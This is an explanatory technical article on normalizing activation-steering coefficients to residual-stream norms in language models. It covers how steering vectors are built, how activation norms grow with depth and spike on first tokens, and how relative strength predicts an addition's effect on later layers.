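# Normalizing steering coefficients to residual stream activation norms

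## What a steering coefficient multiplies

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it or changing the prompt. While the model runs, a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, is added to the numbers at a chosen point in its internal computation. Depending on the vector, this can make the model more agreeable, make it refuse more requests, or make it keep bringing up weddings. The steering coefficient multiplies the vector before the addition and so sets the strength of the steering.

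Choosing that coefficient is hard. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains that the intended behavior never appears if the value is too small, and the model stops producing usable text if it is too large. Published values give little guidance because they range from about 1 to 1,200 for what is formally the same operation.

### The residual stream

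A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector, so the vector after layer 10 is the starting vector plus the updates from the first ten layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, a term that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, take from Elhage and colleagues (2021). Here $h$ stands for the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

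In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 2 7B Chat, has 32 layers, and its $h$ contains 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 vectors $h$, one for each layer at each token position, and a steering vector can be added to any of them.

Vectors of two numbers are enough to show the measurements that matter. The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so $h = (3, 4)$ has length 5. The length of $h$ is the activation norm. Now take a direction $v = (8, 6)$, which has length 10. Dividing it by 10 gives the unit vector $\hat v = (0.8, 0.6)$, which points the same way and has length 1. The projection of $h$ onto $\hat v$ is the sum of the products of their entries:

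$$p = h \cdot \hat v = 3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 4.8$$

The projection measures how far $h$ already extends along that direction. Dividing it by the length of $h$ gives the cosine, here 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The activation $(3, -4)$ also has length 5, but its projection and cosine are both 0.

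Adding $2\hat v$ to either activation raises its projection onto $\hat v$ by exactly 2, but the first activation's length grows from 5 to about 6.9, while the second's grows from 5 to only about 5.4.

### Where the vector comes from

A common construction is the difference of means. Run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't, record $h$ at one layer, average each group, and subtract:

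$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

where $P$ is the group with the concept and $N$ the group without it. Suppose two texts with the concept give $(5, 1)$ and $(7, 3)$, which average to $(6, 2)$, and two texts without it give $(2, -1)$ and $(4, -3)$, which average to $(3, -2)$. Then $v = (3, 4)$, with length 5. Nobody chose that length. It is the distance between the two averages at that layer.

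*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of texts that contain the same multiple-choice question. One text ends in the answer letter that matches the behavior, and the other ends in the letter for the opposite answer. The activations come from the position of that letter. Because the rest of the text is identical, the subtraction cancels much of what is unrelated to the behavior. Raj uses the same method with between 204 pairs (for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown) and 900 pairs (for sycophancy).

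The choice of comparison texts affects the length of $v$ as well as its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish random comparison texts, which lack the concept, from contrastive ones, which express its opposite. If neutral text is halfway between loving and hateful text in activation space, then "loving minus hateful" is twice as long as "loving minus neutral", and the same coefficient moves the activations twice as far.

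The subtraction also removes whatever all activations have in common. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) points out that activations aren't centred on zero but share a sizeable offset in one direction. If we add $(100, 0)$ to all four activations in the example above, the steering vector is still $(3, 4)$, but the average activation with the concept moves from $(6, 2)$ to $(106, 2)$. The steering vector's length falls from 79% of that average activation's length to less than 5%. The shared offset contributes to the length of $h$ but not to the length of $v$, so one length is a poor guide to the other.

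The steering vector also includes any other differences between the two groups of texts, and the coefficient multiplies those too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. A steering vector made from plain averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score on a steering benchmark fell by 46%. Raising the coefficient on such a vector mostly strengthens the topic's influence. Their method, which filters out variation shared with other concepts, reduced the cosine similarity to 0.07.

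Steering directions can also come from principal components or sparse autoencoders. Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), *Representation Engineering* by Zou and colleagues (2023) used the leading principal components of activations under contrasting prompts as concept directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature's decoder vector can serve as a steering vector.

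The length of a steering vector depends on how it is made. Principal components have length 1 by convention. *CircuitSteer* (2026) averages several decoder vectors into one steering vector per layer, aiming to make the coefficient independent of the number of features. Averaging does not fully achieve this, because the length of the average depends on how closely the vectors align. For example, four orthogonal unit vectors average to a vector of length 1/2.

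### The basic intervention

Steering itself is a single addition,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

at a chosen layer and chosen token positions. The later layers then work from $h'$ in place of $h$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept.

Subramani and colleagues (2022) found steering vectors by gradient descent, which took a new optimization run for every vector. Turner and colleagues introduced a simpler method called activation addition. They ran the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", took the difference between the activations, multiplied it by a coefficient, and added the result to the first few positions of a new prompt. Panickssery and colleagues (usually cited in later work as Rimsky et al.) extended this to contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over hundreds of pairs and adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Both papers report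 an upper limit on the coefficient. At +100, one of Turner and colleagues' wedding vectors made GPT-2-XL write broken English, and Panickssery and colleagues kept to a narrow range after larger multipliers degraded open-ended answers.

What counts as a large coefficient varies enormously from paper to paper. The last two rows below come from *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which steers with decoder vectors.

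| Source | Model | Layer | Coefficient | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | 6 to 24 | 1 to 15 | one prompt pair, raw length |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | −2 to 2 | averaged pairs, raw length |
| Jorgensen and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 3 | 60 | difference of means, raw length |
| Jorgensen and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 25 | 3 | difference of means, raw length |
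| *Compositional Literary Primitives* | Llama | varies | 8 to 14 | decoder vector, length 1 |
| *Compositional Literary Primitives* | Gemma | varies | 200 to 1,200 | decoder vector, length 1 |

Jorgensen and colleagues used a coefficient of 60 for GPT-2 Small and 3 for Llama-2. The table doesn't give the length of $v$ or $h$, so we can't tell whether they steered GPT-2 Small twenty times as hard as Llama-2.

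*Compositional Literary Primitives* attributes the gap between its Llama and Gemma coefficients mainly to a difference in convention, since one autoencoder has decoder vectors of length 1 and the other has decoder vectors of any length. But the paper's formula divides each decoder vector by its length before multiplying by the coefficient, so the coefficient equals the length of the addition under either convention. If the experiments followed the formula, the additions to Gemma were many times longer than those to Llama, and larger activations in Gemma would be the natural explanation.

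### Relative strength

A steering vector of length 8 with a coefficient of 5 produces an addition of length 5 × 8 = 40. Scaling the same vector to length 1 and using a coefficient of 40 produces an addition with the same length and direction. The two interventions are identical, although one paper would report a coefficient of 5 and the other 40.

The effect of those 40 units depends on the length of the activation $h$ they are added to. The added vector is 40% as long as $h$ if $h$ has length 100, but only 10% as long if $h$ has length 400. Both cases can occur within one model, because activation norms tend to grow with depth, as *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for Gemma 2 2B.

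The ratio in this example is the relative strength of the intervention:

$$\eta = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{\|h\|} = \frac{|\alpha| \, \|v\|}{\|h\|}$$

The ratio is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Its denominator can be the activation norm of the token being steered, which is how Xenos and colleagues scale their additions. Raj instead divides by $r_\ell$, the average activation norm at layer $\ell$ when the unsteered model runs on a sample of text. Raj also rescales the vectors for all seven behaviors to the same length within each layer, but notes that $\alpha$ still can't be compared between layers or models because the size of the residual stream differs.

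*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images and text, reports activation norms of roughly 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24 and difference-of-means vectors with lengths of 33 to 59. Adding the raw vector with a coefficient of 1 therefore makes a change about one seventh the size of the activation norm. If a coefficient of 1 had meant one full activation norm, the change would have been about seven times larger. The study rejected that scale on the expectation that the text would become incoherent.

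The fraction also varies within a single model family. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured it in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the raw vector's norm was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. Using the same $\alpha$ across that family therefore adds a vector that is more than twice as large, relative to the activation norm, in one model as in another.

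Turner and colleagues steer at the high end of relative strength. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector works on GPT-2-XL at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. They estimate that the added vector is then nearly ten times as long as the original activation and makes up about 90% of the residual stream at those positions. Surprisingly, the model still writes sentences. This may be partly because the vector is added only at the first few positions, so it affects the later tokens, which produce the output, indirectly. A reported relative strength therefore needs to specify which tokens receive the addition before it is compared with another.

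Relative strength also measures only size, not direction. Raj took 109 working interventions and replaced each learned vector with random vectors of the same length, which leaves $\eta$ unchanged. The learned vectors had moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones moved it by almost nothing.

### Three ways to set the coefficient, and what it means for a setting to transfer

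With a fixed multiplier, the user chooses $\alpha$ once, usually by trying several values, and applies it everywhere. With a fraction of the norm, the user chooses $\eta$, and the length of the added vector scales with the measured activation norm. With a target projection, the user chooses the value of $p$ that $h$ should have after steering, and each activation is changed by the amount needed to reach it.

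*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes constant additions for being the same size regardless of how much of the behavior is already present. Setting a target projection addresses this. In the two-number example, the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ had projections of 4.8 and 0. A constant addition of length 2 raises them to 6.8 and 2. A target projection of 6.8 also adds 2 to the first, but 6.8 to the second.

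In each scheme, the user sets one number (an $\alpha$, an $\eta$ or a target $p$). That setting is transferable if the same number changes the behavior and damages the text by similar amounts at another layer, on another prompt or in another model. For models with different numbers of layers, "the same layer" usually means the same fractional depth, which is the layer's index divided by the last layer's index. Layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, has a fractional depth of 0.42.

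By this definition, a setting that produces equally strong refusals in two models but leaves one of them unable to do arithmetic has not transferred. Matching the relative size of the addition does not guarantee transfer either. Two interventions with $\eta = 0.2$ are equally large relative to their activations by construction, but only an experiment can show whether they are equally effective or equally harmful.

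## How activation norms vary with depth, model and token

In most language models, activation norms grow from layer to layer, and within one layer a few tokens can have norms hundreds of times larger than the rest.

### Growth with depth

*Control Reinforcement Learning* credits the observation to Heimersheim and Turner (2023), who ran dozens of prompts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and recorded the length of $h$ at every layer. They left the first token out of their averages because it behaves differently. Between layers 5 and 41, the average length grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer.

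Over 48 layers that rate compounds to $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$. The figure stretches the rate to layers outside the range where it held; over the 36 layers from 5 to 41, growth was about 4.9-fold. A steering addition that is 40% as long as $h$ at layer 5 is therefore only about 8% as long as $h$ at layer 41. (Some papers report the variance of the entries of $h$ instead of its length. Variance goes with the square of length, so 8.3-fold growth in length is 68-fold growth in variance.)

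In most of the other models Heimersheim and Turner tried, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, and it fell over the last two layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

Newer models show the same upward trend. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that norms increase with depth in seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, write that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers, far more than the eightfold growth in GPT-2 XL.

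The growth rate doesn't seem to carry over to other models, so anyone who needs the norm at a particular layer has to measure it. *FearCaut-Qwen* reported a range of norms for layers 22 to 24. If the lowest value is from layer 22 and the highest is from layer 24, the norm grew by about 27% per layer. Gemma 7B doesn't follow the same pattern at all. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), its token norms start very high, fall for every token except the first, and rise again in the late layers.

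Wu and colleagues state that the norm also grows with model size, and they scale their additions to compensate. Width would account for some of this growth. If the entries of $h$ have the same typical size in two models, a vector with 4,096 entries has 2.3 times the norm of one with 768.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* steered Gemma 2 2B with the same fixed coefficients at different layers and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Large coefficients reduced accuracy more at early layers, which the paper attributes to norm growth. This fits the fact that a fixed coefficient is larger relative to the smaller norms at early layers, although those layers might also be more fragile for reasons unrelated to norm.

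### Why nothing shrinks the running sum

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are pre-norm transformers. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A block takes a normalized copy of $h$, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

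Here $F$ is the block's computation, $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, and RMSNorm is the normalization that Llama and Qwen use.

The vector $h = (3, 4)$ has length 5, and its normalized copy is about $(0.85, 1.13)$. The vector $(30, 40)$ is ten times as long but has the same normalized copy, so the block computes the same update for both. If that update is $(1, 0)$, it lengthens the short vector from 5 to 5.7, a rise of 13%, and the long one from 50 to 50.6, a rise of 1.2%.

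The length of $h$ therefore hardly affects what the next block computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes residual magnitude as close to free in the forward pass for this reason. The architecture also has no built-in mechanism for reducing the length. A block can shorten $h$ only by writing a vector that points against it, and the normalized copy carries no information about how long that vector would have to be.

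The residual stream vector $h$ gets longer with depth even when every layer's update is the same size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through the simplest case, in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$, so $h$ has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$.

Square-root growth is too slow to produce the GPT-2 XL curve. From layer 5 to layer 41 it would multiply the norm by 2.9, not 4.9, and by layer 41 the norm would be rising by only 1.2% per layer. For the norm to keep growing by 4.5% per layer, the updates have to get longer. An update at right angles to $h$ and $c$ times as long multiplies the norm by $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. It therefore has to be 30% as long as $h$ to add 4.5%, while an update that points the same way as $h$ needs to be only 4.5% as long.

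Heimersheim and Turner found that the norms of attention and MLP outputs grow at about the same exponential rate as the norm of the residual stream, although attention outputs seem to drop off from around layer 30. They also found that outputs uncorrelated with the existing activation $h$ would have produced much less growth than they measured, so part of each update points along $h$.

### Where the longer updates come from

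Every block gets an input of standard length, so the later blocks' larger outputs must come from either their weights or some other property of their inputs. Heimersheim and Turner tested this by feeding normalized random vectors to the feed-forward blocks. The outputs still grew with layer number, and from layer 30 to 43 they grew at the same rate as in the real model. The matrices that determine the size of attention outputs also grew at a similar rate. Both results suggest that the weights cause the growth. However, the random inputs weren't a close match for real activations, because they switched on about four times as many neurons and produced much larger outputs.

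One likely place for this growth is the gain, a learned multiplier for each dimension applied after normalization (the formula above omits it). *Learning in Compact Spaces* favors this explanation because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps the other weights small. Heimersheim and Turner note that gains are often exempt from this penalty. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 models from nine families and found that the gains before the feed-forward blocks increase with depth. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of dimensions follow nearly the same rising curve.

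Evidence is mixed on whether block outputs drive the growth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tracked variance during the training of models with different depths. The variance of the stream grew substantially with depth, while the variance inside the attention and feed-forward blocks grew only moderately. The paper interprets this as a sign that the running sum itself contributes to the growth. Feed-forward outputs grew faster than attention outputs.

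Theoretical results are consistent with either account. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the size of the final hidden states has an upper bound, which grows exponentially with the number of layers at a rate that depends on weight decay. This bound allows the hidden states to grow exponentially but doesn't prove that they do.

### Overwriting instead of cancelling

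Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation for why training would favor larger and larger updates is that, in a pre-norm model, it is hard to delete information and easy to outweigh it. To remove a feature that contributes 3 units to an $h$ of length 5, a later block has to write −3 in that direction. If the feature contributes 30 units to an $h$ of length 50, the block has to write −30, but the normalized copy it reads is identical in the two cases. Writing each new update at a slightly larger scale avoids the problem, because the old feature then shrinks relative to the rest of $h$. At 4.5% growth per layer, its share of the total halves about every 16 layers.

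They called this a guess, and readers offered explanations that depend less on the growth being useful. One suggested that gradient descent changes the last layers most, which would leave them with the largest weights, but conceded that the curve from a toy simulation of this wasn't exponential. Another argued that systems which repeatedly apply similar steps tend to grow or shrink exponentially anyway, as gradients do when they explode or vanish, but admitted that normalization complicates the comparison. On that account, the growth need not benefit the model, and the weight measurements fit it as well as they fit the overwriting explanation. The falling norms in the last layers of some EleutherAI models count against a strict version of the overwriting explanation, since those models evidently do cancel something. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that a model may learn to predict the length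 of $h$ well enough to cancel it.

Srivastava and Kanan offer another interpretation of the growth, as a code that marks each layer's depth. They built this code into the architecture by scaling and rotating one shared set of gains according to layer number. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model matched the loss of an ordinary pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute. The variance of its residual stream was 4 to 100 times larger, so its activation norms were 2 to 10 times larger. Large norms are evidently compatible with good training, but the result doesn't establish whether overwriting is the reason.

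### Where the normalization sits

Post-norm transformers normalize the sum itself:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{Norm}(h + F(h))$$

This resets the length after every block, so the norm can't build up. In pre-norm models, by contrast, *SiameseNorm* (2026) says that each block updates an ever larger sum and deep blocks have less and less influence. When *SiameseNorm* raised the starting length in a pre-norm model from about 2 to about 45, the norms became more even across the early layers, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.4.

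Peri-norm, or sandwich normalization, keeps the normalization at the input of each block and adds another at its output:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(h)))$$

The second normalization limits each update but not the sum, so $h$ can still grow. If every update had length 1, the sum of $L$ updates would have length at most $L$. But the output normalization also has gains, which can lengthen the updates again.

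Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have these extra normalizations after both the attention and the feed-forward block. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, switched them off in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, without retraining. The activations at different layers became almost indistinguishable on the paper's similarity measure. This may be because a few unnormalized updates became so large that later layers could barely change the residual stream.

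They also briefly trained 270-million-parameter versions from scratch. The first token's norm peaked at about 1.5 times that of other tokens with the extra normalizations, and at about 5.5 times without them. The output normalizations therefore seem to limit extreme first-token norms, at least early in training, but measurements across prompts show that they don't make Gemma's activations uniform.

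### Spread across tokens at one layer

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A value of 10% means that norms typically differ from the mean by about a tenth. Their samples came from ten collections of text, including web pages, news, scientific papers and code. The table gives the average across these collections at 75% of each model's depth.

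| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

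In a summary of the work, Aparin and Gaintseva report that norms typically vary by 10–15% across tokens in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen. A constant addition therefore has nearly the same relative strength on most of those tokens. If a token's norm is 10% above average, the addition is about 9% weaker relative to that norm than it is for an average token.

Gemma's norms vary much more between tokens, with a coefficient of variation of 53%. A token one standard deviation below the average has less than a third of the norm of a token one standard deviation above it, so the same addition is more than three times as strong on the token with the smaller norm. The variation also depends on the kind of text. Gemma's coefficient of variation ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, while that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stays between 5% and 13%. Aparin and Gaintseva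 attribute Gemma's spread to its output normalizations, but this remains a hypothesis because they compared finished models that differ in many other ways. They also had to search a much wider range of coefficients to steer Gemma, which fits the large Gemma coefficients in the earlier table.

Gemma's figure falls to 21% during generation, much closer to the other instruction-tuned models. Steering acts on these generated tokens while the model writes its answer, so the last-prompt-token figure probably overstates the difficulty. The figure for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B instead rises, from 9% on the last prompt token to 90% on generated text.

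The huge values for all prompt tokens come largely from the start of the prompt. Imagine 100 tokens, of which 99 have norm 1 and the first has norm 100. The coefficient of variation is then about 495%, even though 99 of the tokens are identical in length. (The average is 1.99, so the one outlier has also doubled any norm estimate based on a plain average.)

### First tokens and outlier dimensions

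The first token's activation has a large norm because a few of its dimensions hold values that can reach the thousands, known as massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they remain through the middle layers until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at the seventh layer's feed-forward block and disappear in the last two layers.

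The early feed-forward block works as an amplifier. In the affected dimensions, its output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized activation, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Doubling a token's projection onto $s$ quadruples the output. Most tokens have almost no projection onto $s$, so nothing much happens to them.

The first token produces massive activations because of its position. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention block applies the same fixed linear map to the first token in every prompt, and that map turns it toward $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in the first position, more than 98% of items produced massive activations in all seven models they checked.

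Late blocks can cancel such large values because the values are nearly the same in every prompt, so the model can learn the right amount to subtract. Heimersheim and Turner had similarly noted that their argument that cancelling is hard doesn't apply to the first token, because its activation is predictable.

Large norms can come from attention as well as from the feed-forward amplifier. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) traced the largest jump in GPT-2 Medium to attention in layer 3, where the first token's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600. In a version of the model without layer normalization, the first token's norm stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer.

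Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see what the outliers depend on. The largest activation was 3,818 in the ordinary pre-norm model and 520 in the model with sandwich normalization, which also predicted text slightly better. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275. Outliers this large therefore result from particular design and training choices, and a model can work well without them.

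Current open models differ greatly in how the first token's norm compares with the norms of other tokens. Gahtan and colleagues made this comparison at every layer. The table lists the largest ratio for some of their models and the layer where it occurs.

| Model | Largest first-token ratio | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 203 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 5.7 | 7 |
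| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.5 | 22 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.7 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.5 | 1 |

At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, a steering vector with a relative strength of 0.4 on an ordinary token has a relative strength of about 0.001 on the first token. In OLMo 2 13B, the difference in activation norm between the first token and the rest is hardly worth correcting for.

A model's family name is a poor guide to its activation norms. Qwen3 8B has massive activations, while first-token norms in the Qwen3.5 models are fairly modest. Massive activations can also persist under a new attention design. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found them on the first token in the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, even though each attention head in the GPT-OSS models has a learned way to attend to nothing, which could have made a special first token unnecessary. Gates on the attention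 output seem to reduce them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125.

Leaving out the first position removes the most consistent outlier but not necessarily all of them. Sun and colleagues found that periods and newlines later in a prompt can also become outliers, because some early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token has to.

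## What an addition of a given relative size does

Each block operates on a normalized copy of the residual stream, so an addition's relative strength is a better first estimate of how strongly it steers than its absolute norm.

### Why the ratio matters

Write $\hat h$ for the activation scaled to length 1, and take a positive coefficient. The added vector is then $\eta$ times as long as $h$, so the steered activation is

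$$h' = h + \alpha v = \|h\|\,(\hat h + \eta \hat v)$$

The factor $\|h\|$ cancels when the next block normalizes its input:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h') = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{\hat h + \eta \hat v}{\|\hat h + \eta \hat v\|}$$

Adding 40 units to an activation of length 100 therefore has exactly the same effect on the next block's input as adding 160 units to an activation of length 400 that points the same way. The learned gains stretch the normalized vector afterwards, but they stretch it identically whatever its original length was. (GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the average entry, which doesn't change the argument.)

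Adding vectors of the same length at every layer can complicate a comparison between layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added unit-length concept vectors to two sentences in a prompt, with a larger coefficient on one, and asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct which sentence had the stronger addition. With coefficients of 3 and 7, the model was right 83% of the time at layer 3, but its accuracy averaged 47% for additions at layers 15 to 30, no better than guessing. The late additions were also smaller relative to $h$, because the coefficients were the same at every layer while activation norms in this model grow with depth. The experiment can't separate this explanation from that of Hahami and colleagues, who conclude that late additions leave too few layers for the model to process the signal.

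### How far the activation turns

Let $\kappa$ be the cosine between $h$ and the steering vector before steering. The projection of $h'$ onto $\hat v$ is $\|h\|(\kappa + \eta)$. Squaring $\hat h + \eta \hat v$ gives $1 + 2\kappa\eta + \eta^2$, so the new norm is

$$\|h'\| = \|h\|\sqrt{1 + 2\kappa\eta + \eta^2}$$

and dividing the projection by this norm gives the new cosine:

$$\cos(h', v) = \frac{\kappa + \eta}{\sqrt{1 + 2\kappa\eta + \eta^2}}$$

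In the earlier two-number example, the activations are $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ and the addition has length 2, so $\eta = 0.4$ for both. The first activation already points almost along $\hat v$, and the addition raises its cosine with $\hat v$ from $\kappa = 0.96$ to 0.98, a turn of less than 5 degrees. The second starts at $\kappa = 0$ and turns by about 22 degrees. The turn therefore depends on the activation's starting angle to the steering vector as well as on the relative strength.

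The table assumes $\kappa = 0$. Its last column gives the scale of the token's original content in the next block's input, relative to an unsteered run.

| $\eta$ | Cosine after steering | Angle turned | Increase in norm | Original content after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 26.6° | 11.8% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45.0° | 41.4% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 63.4° | 123.6% | 45% |

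At $\kappa = 0$, doubling a small $\eta$ roughly doubles the angle but quadruples the increase in norm. The angle levels off as $\eta$ grows. Going from $\eta = 1$ to $\eta = 2$ adds only 18 degrees, and no addition can turn $h$ by more than 90 degrees.

An addition can also shorten $h$. If $\kappa = -0.5$, an addition with $\eta = 0.5$ cancels the part of $h$ that pointed away from the concept, and the norm falls by 13%.

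### Very strong steering erases the token

As $\eta$ grows, the cosine tends to 1 for any $\kappa$, so the direction of $h$ approaches that of $v$. At a relative strength of 10, close to what Turner and colleagues used for their anger vector, the token's original content enters the next block at only about a tenth of its usual scale.

Different tokens also become hard to tell apart. If two activations are orthogonal to each other and to the steering vector, steering both with the same $\eta$ raises their cosine similarity from 0 to $\eta^2/(1+\eta^2)$, which is 0.2 at $\eta = 0.5$, 0.8 at $\eta = 2$ and 0.99 at $\eta = 10$.

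Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ at every token position makes the model predict the same next token for every prompt. The running sum carries $\alpha v$ to the end of the model, while the blocks' updates stay bounded because their inputs have a standard length. In the limit, the final normalization therefore leaves only the direction of $v$. In their experiments, prediction error accordingly rose and then levelled off at very large coefficients. With a "joy" vector and a coefficient of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

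In their theory, the error grows with the square of the coefficient near zero, so halving a small addition should cut the added error to a quarter while roughly halving the angle by which it turns the activation. The theory uses a much simplified model with no normalization, but the error curves of the real models they tested were also U-shaped around zero.

Experiments that report relative strength mostly stay below 1. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass from one model to another, steers with additions of 0.46, 0.70 and 0.93 times the layer's mean norm in its main results. It also tests 1.39, but only to find where the output breaks down.

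### What later layers do to the addition

The formulas describe the input to the next block exactly, but say less about the blocks after it. Suppose the later layers compute the same updates as they would have without steering. The added vector then keeps its full length in the residual stream while the rest of the stream grows around it. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, its share after $k$ layers is

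$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta}{1.045^k}$$

which is 2.4 times smaller after 20 layers. An addition with $\eta = 0.5$ has a relative strength of about 0.21 by then, and the angle between the steered and unsteered streams shrinks from 27 to 12 degrees (again for $\kappa = 0$).

Later layers compute different updates, though, because the addition has changed their inputs. These updates can cancel the added vector, reinforce it or write something new to the residual stream.

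Hahami and colleagues found evidence of cancelling. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without an added steering vector and compared the two residual streams layer by layer. The cosine between the streams drifted back toward 1, which dilution alone would produce. They also projected the difference between the streams onto the steering vector. Dilution would leave this projection unchanged, but it decayed exponentially, so later layers must have written in the direction opposite to the steering vector.

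*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports something similar in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. These models keep an internal estimate of how far the refinement has progressed. The experimenters altered this estimate at layer 6 and used small trained readouts to recover it at deeper layers. By the final layers, the readouts gave nearly the same values as in an unaltered run.

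This may happen because ordinary models already contain parts that cancel each other. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an early component that raises a token's score by $x$ and a later feed-forward layer that responds by lowering it by $0.7x$, leaving a net effect of $0.3x$. If the later layer responds to a steering vector in the same way, 70% of the addition's direct effect disappears. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), other researchers have found similar compensation in attention layers and in models whose layers they had swapped.

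Attention can also amplify the effect of an addition. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) analyzes this in Gemma 2 2B. An attention head takes a weighted average over tokens and passes it through a fixed matrix. If every token carries the same steering vector, every average contains it, so the head writes the same extra vector for any prompt, apart from a scale factor due to normalization. Many heads in many layers can do this, and their extra vectors needn't point along $v$. An addition can therefore lose most of its own length and still have a large effect through the heads' extra vectors.

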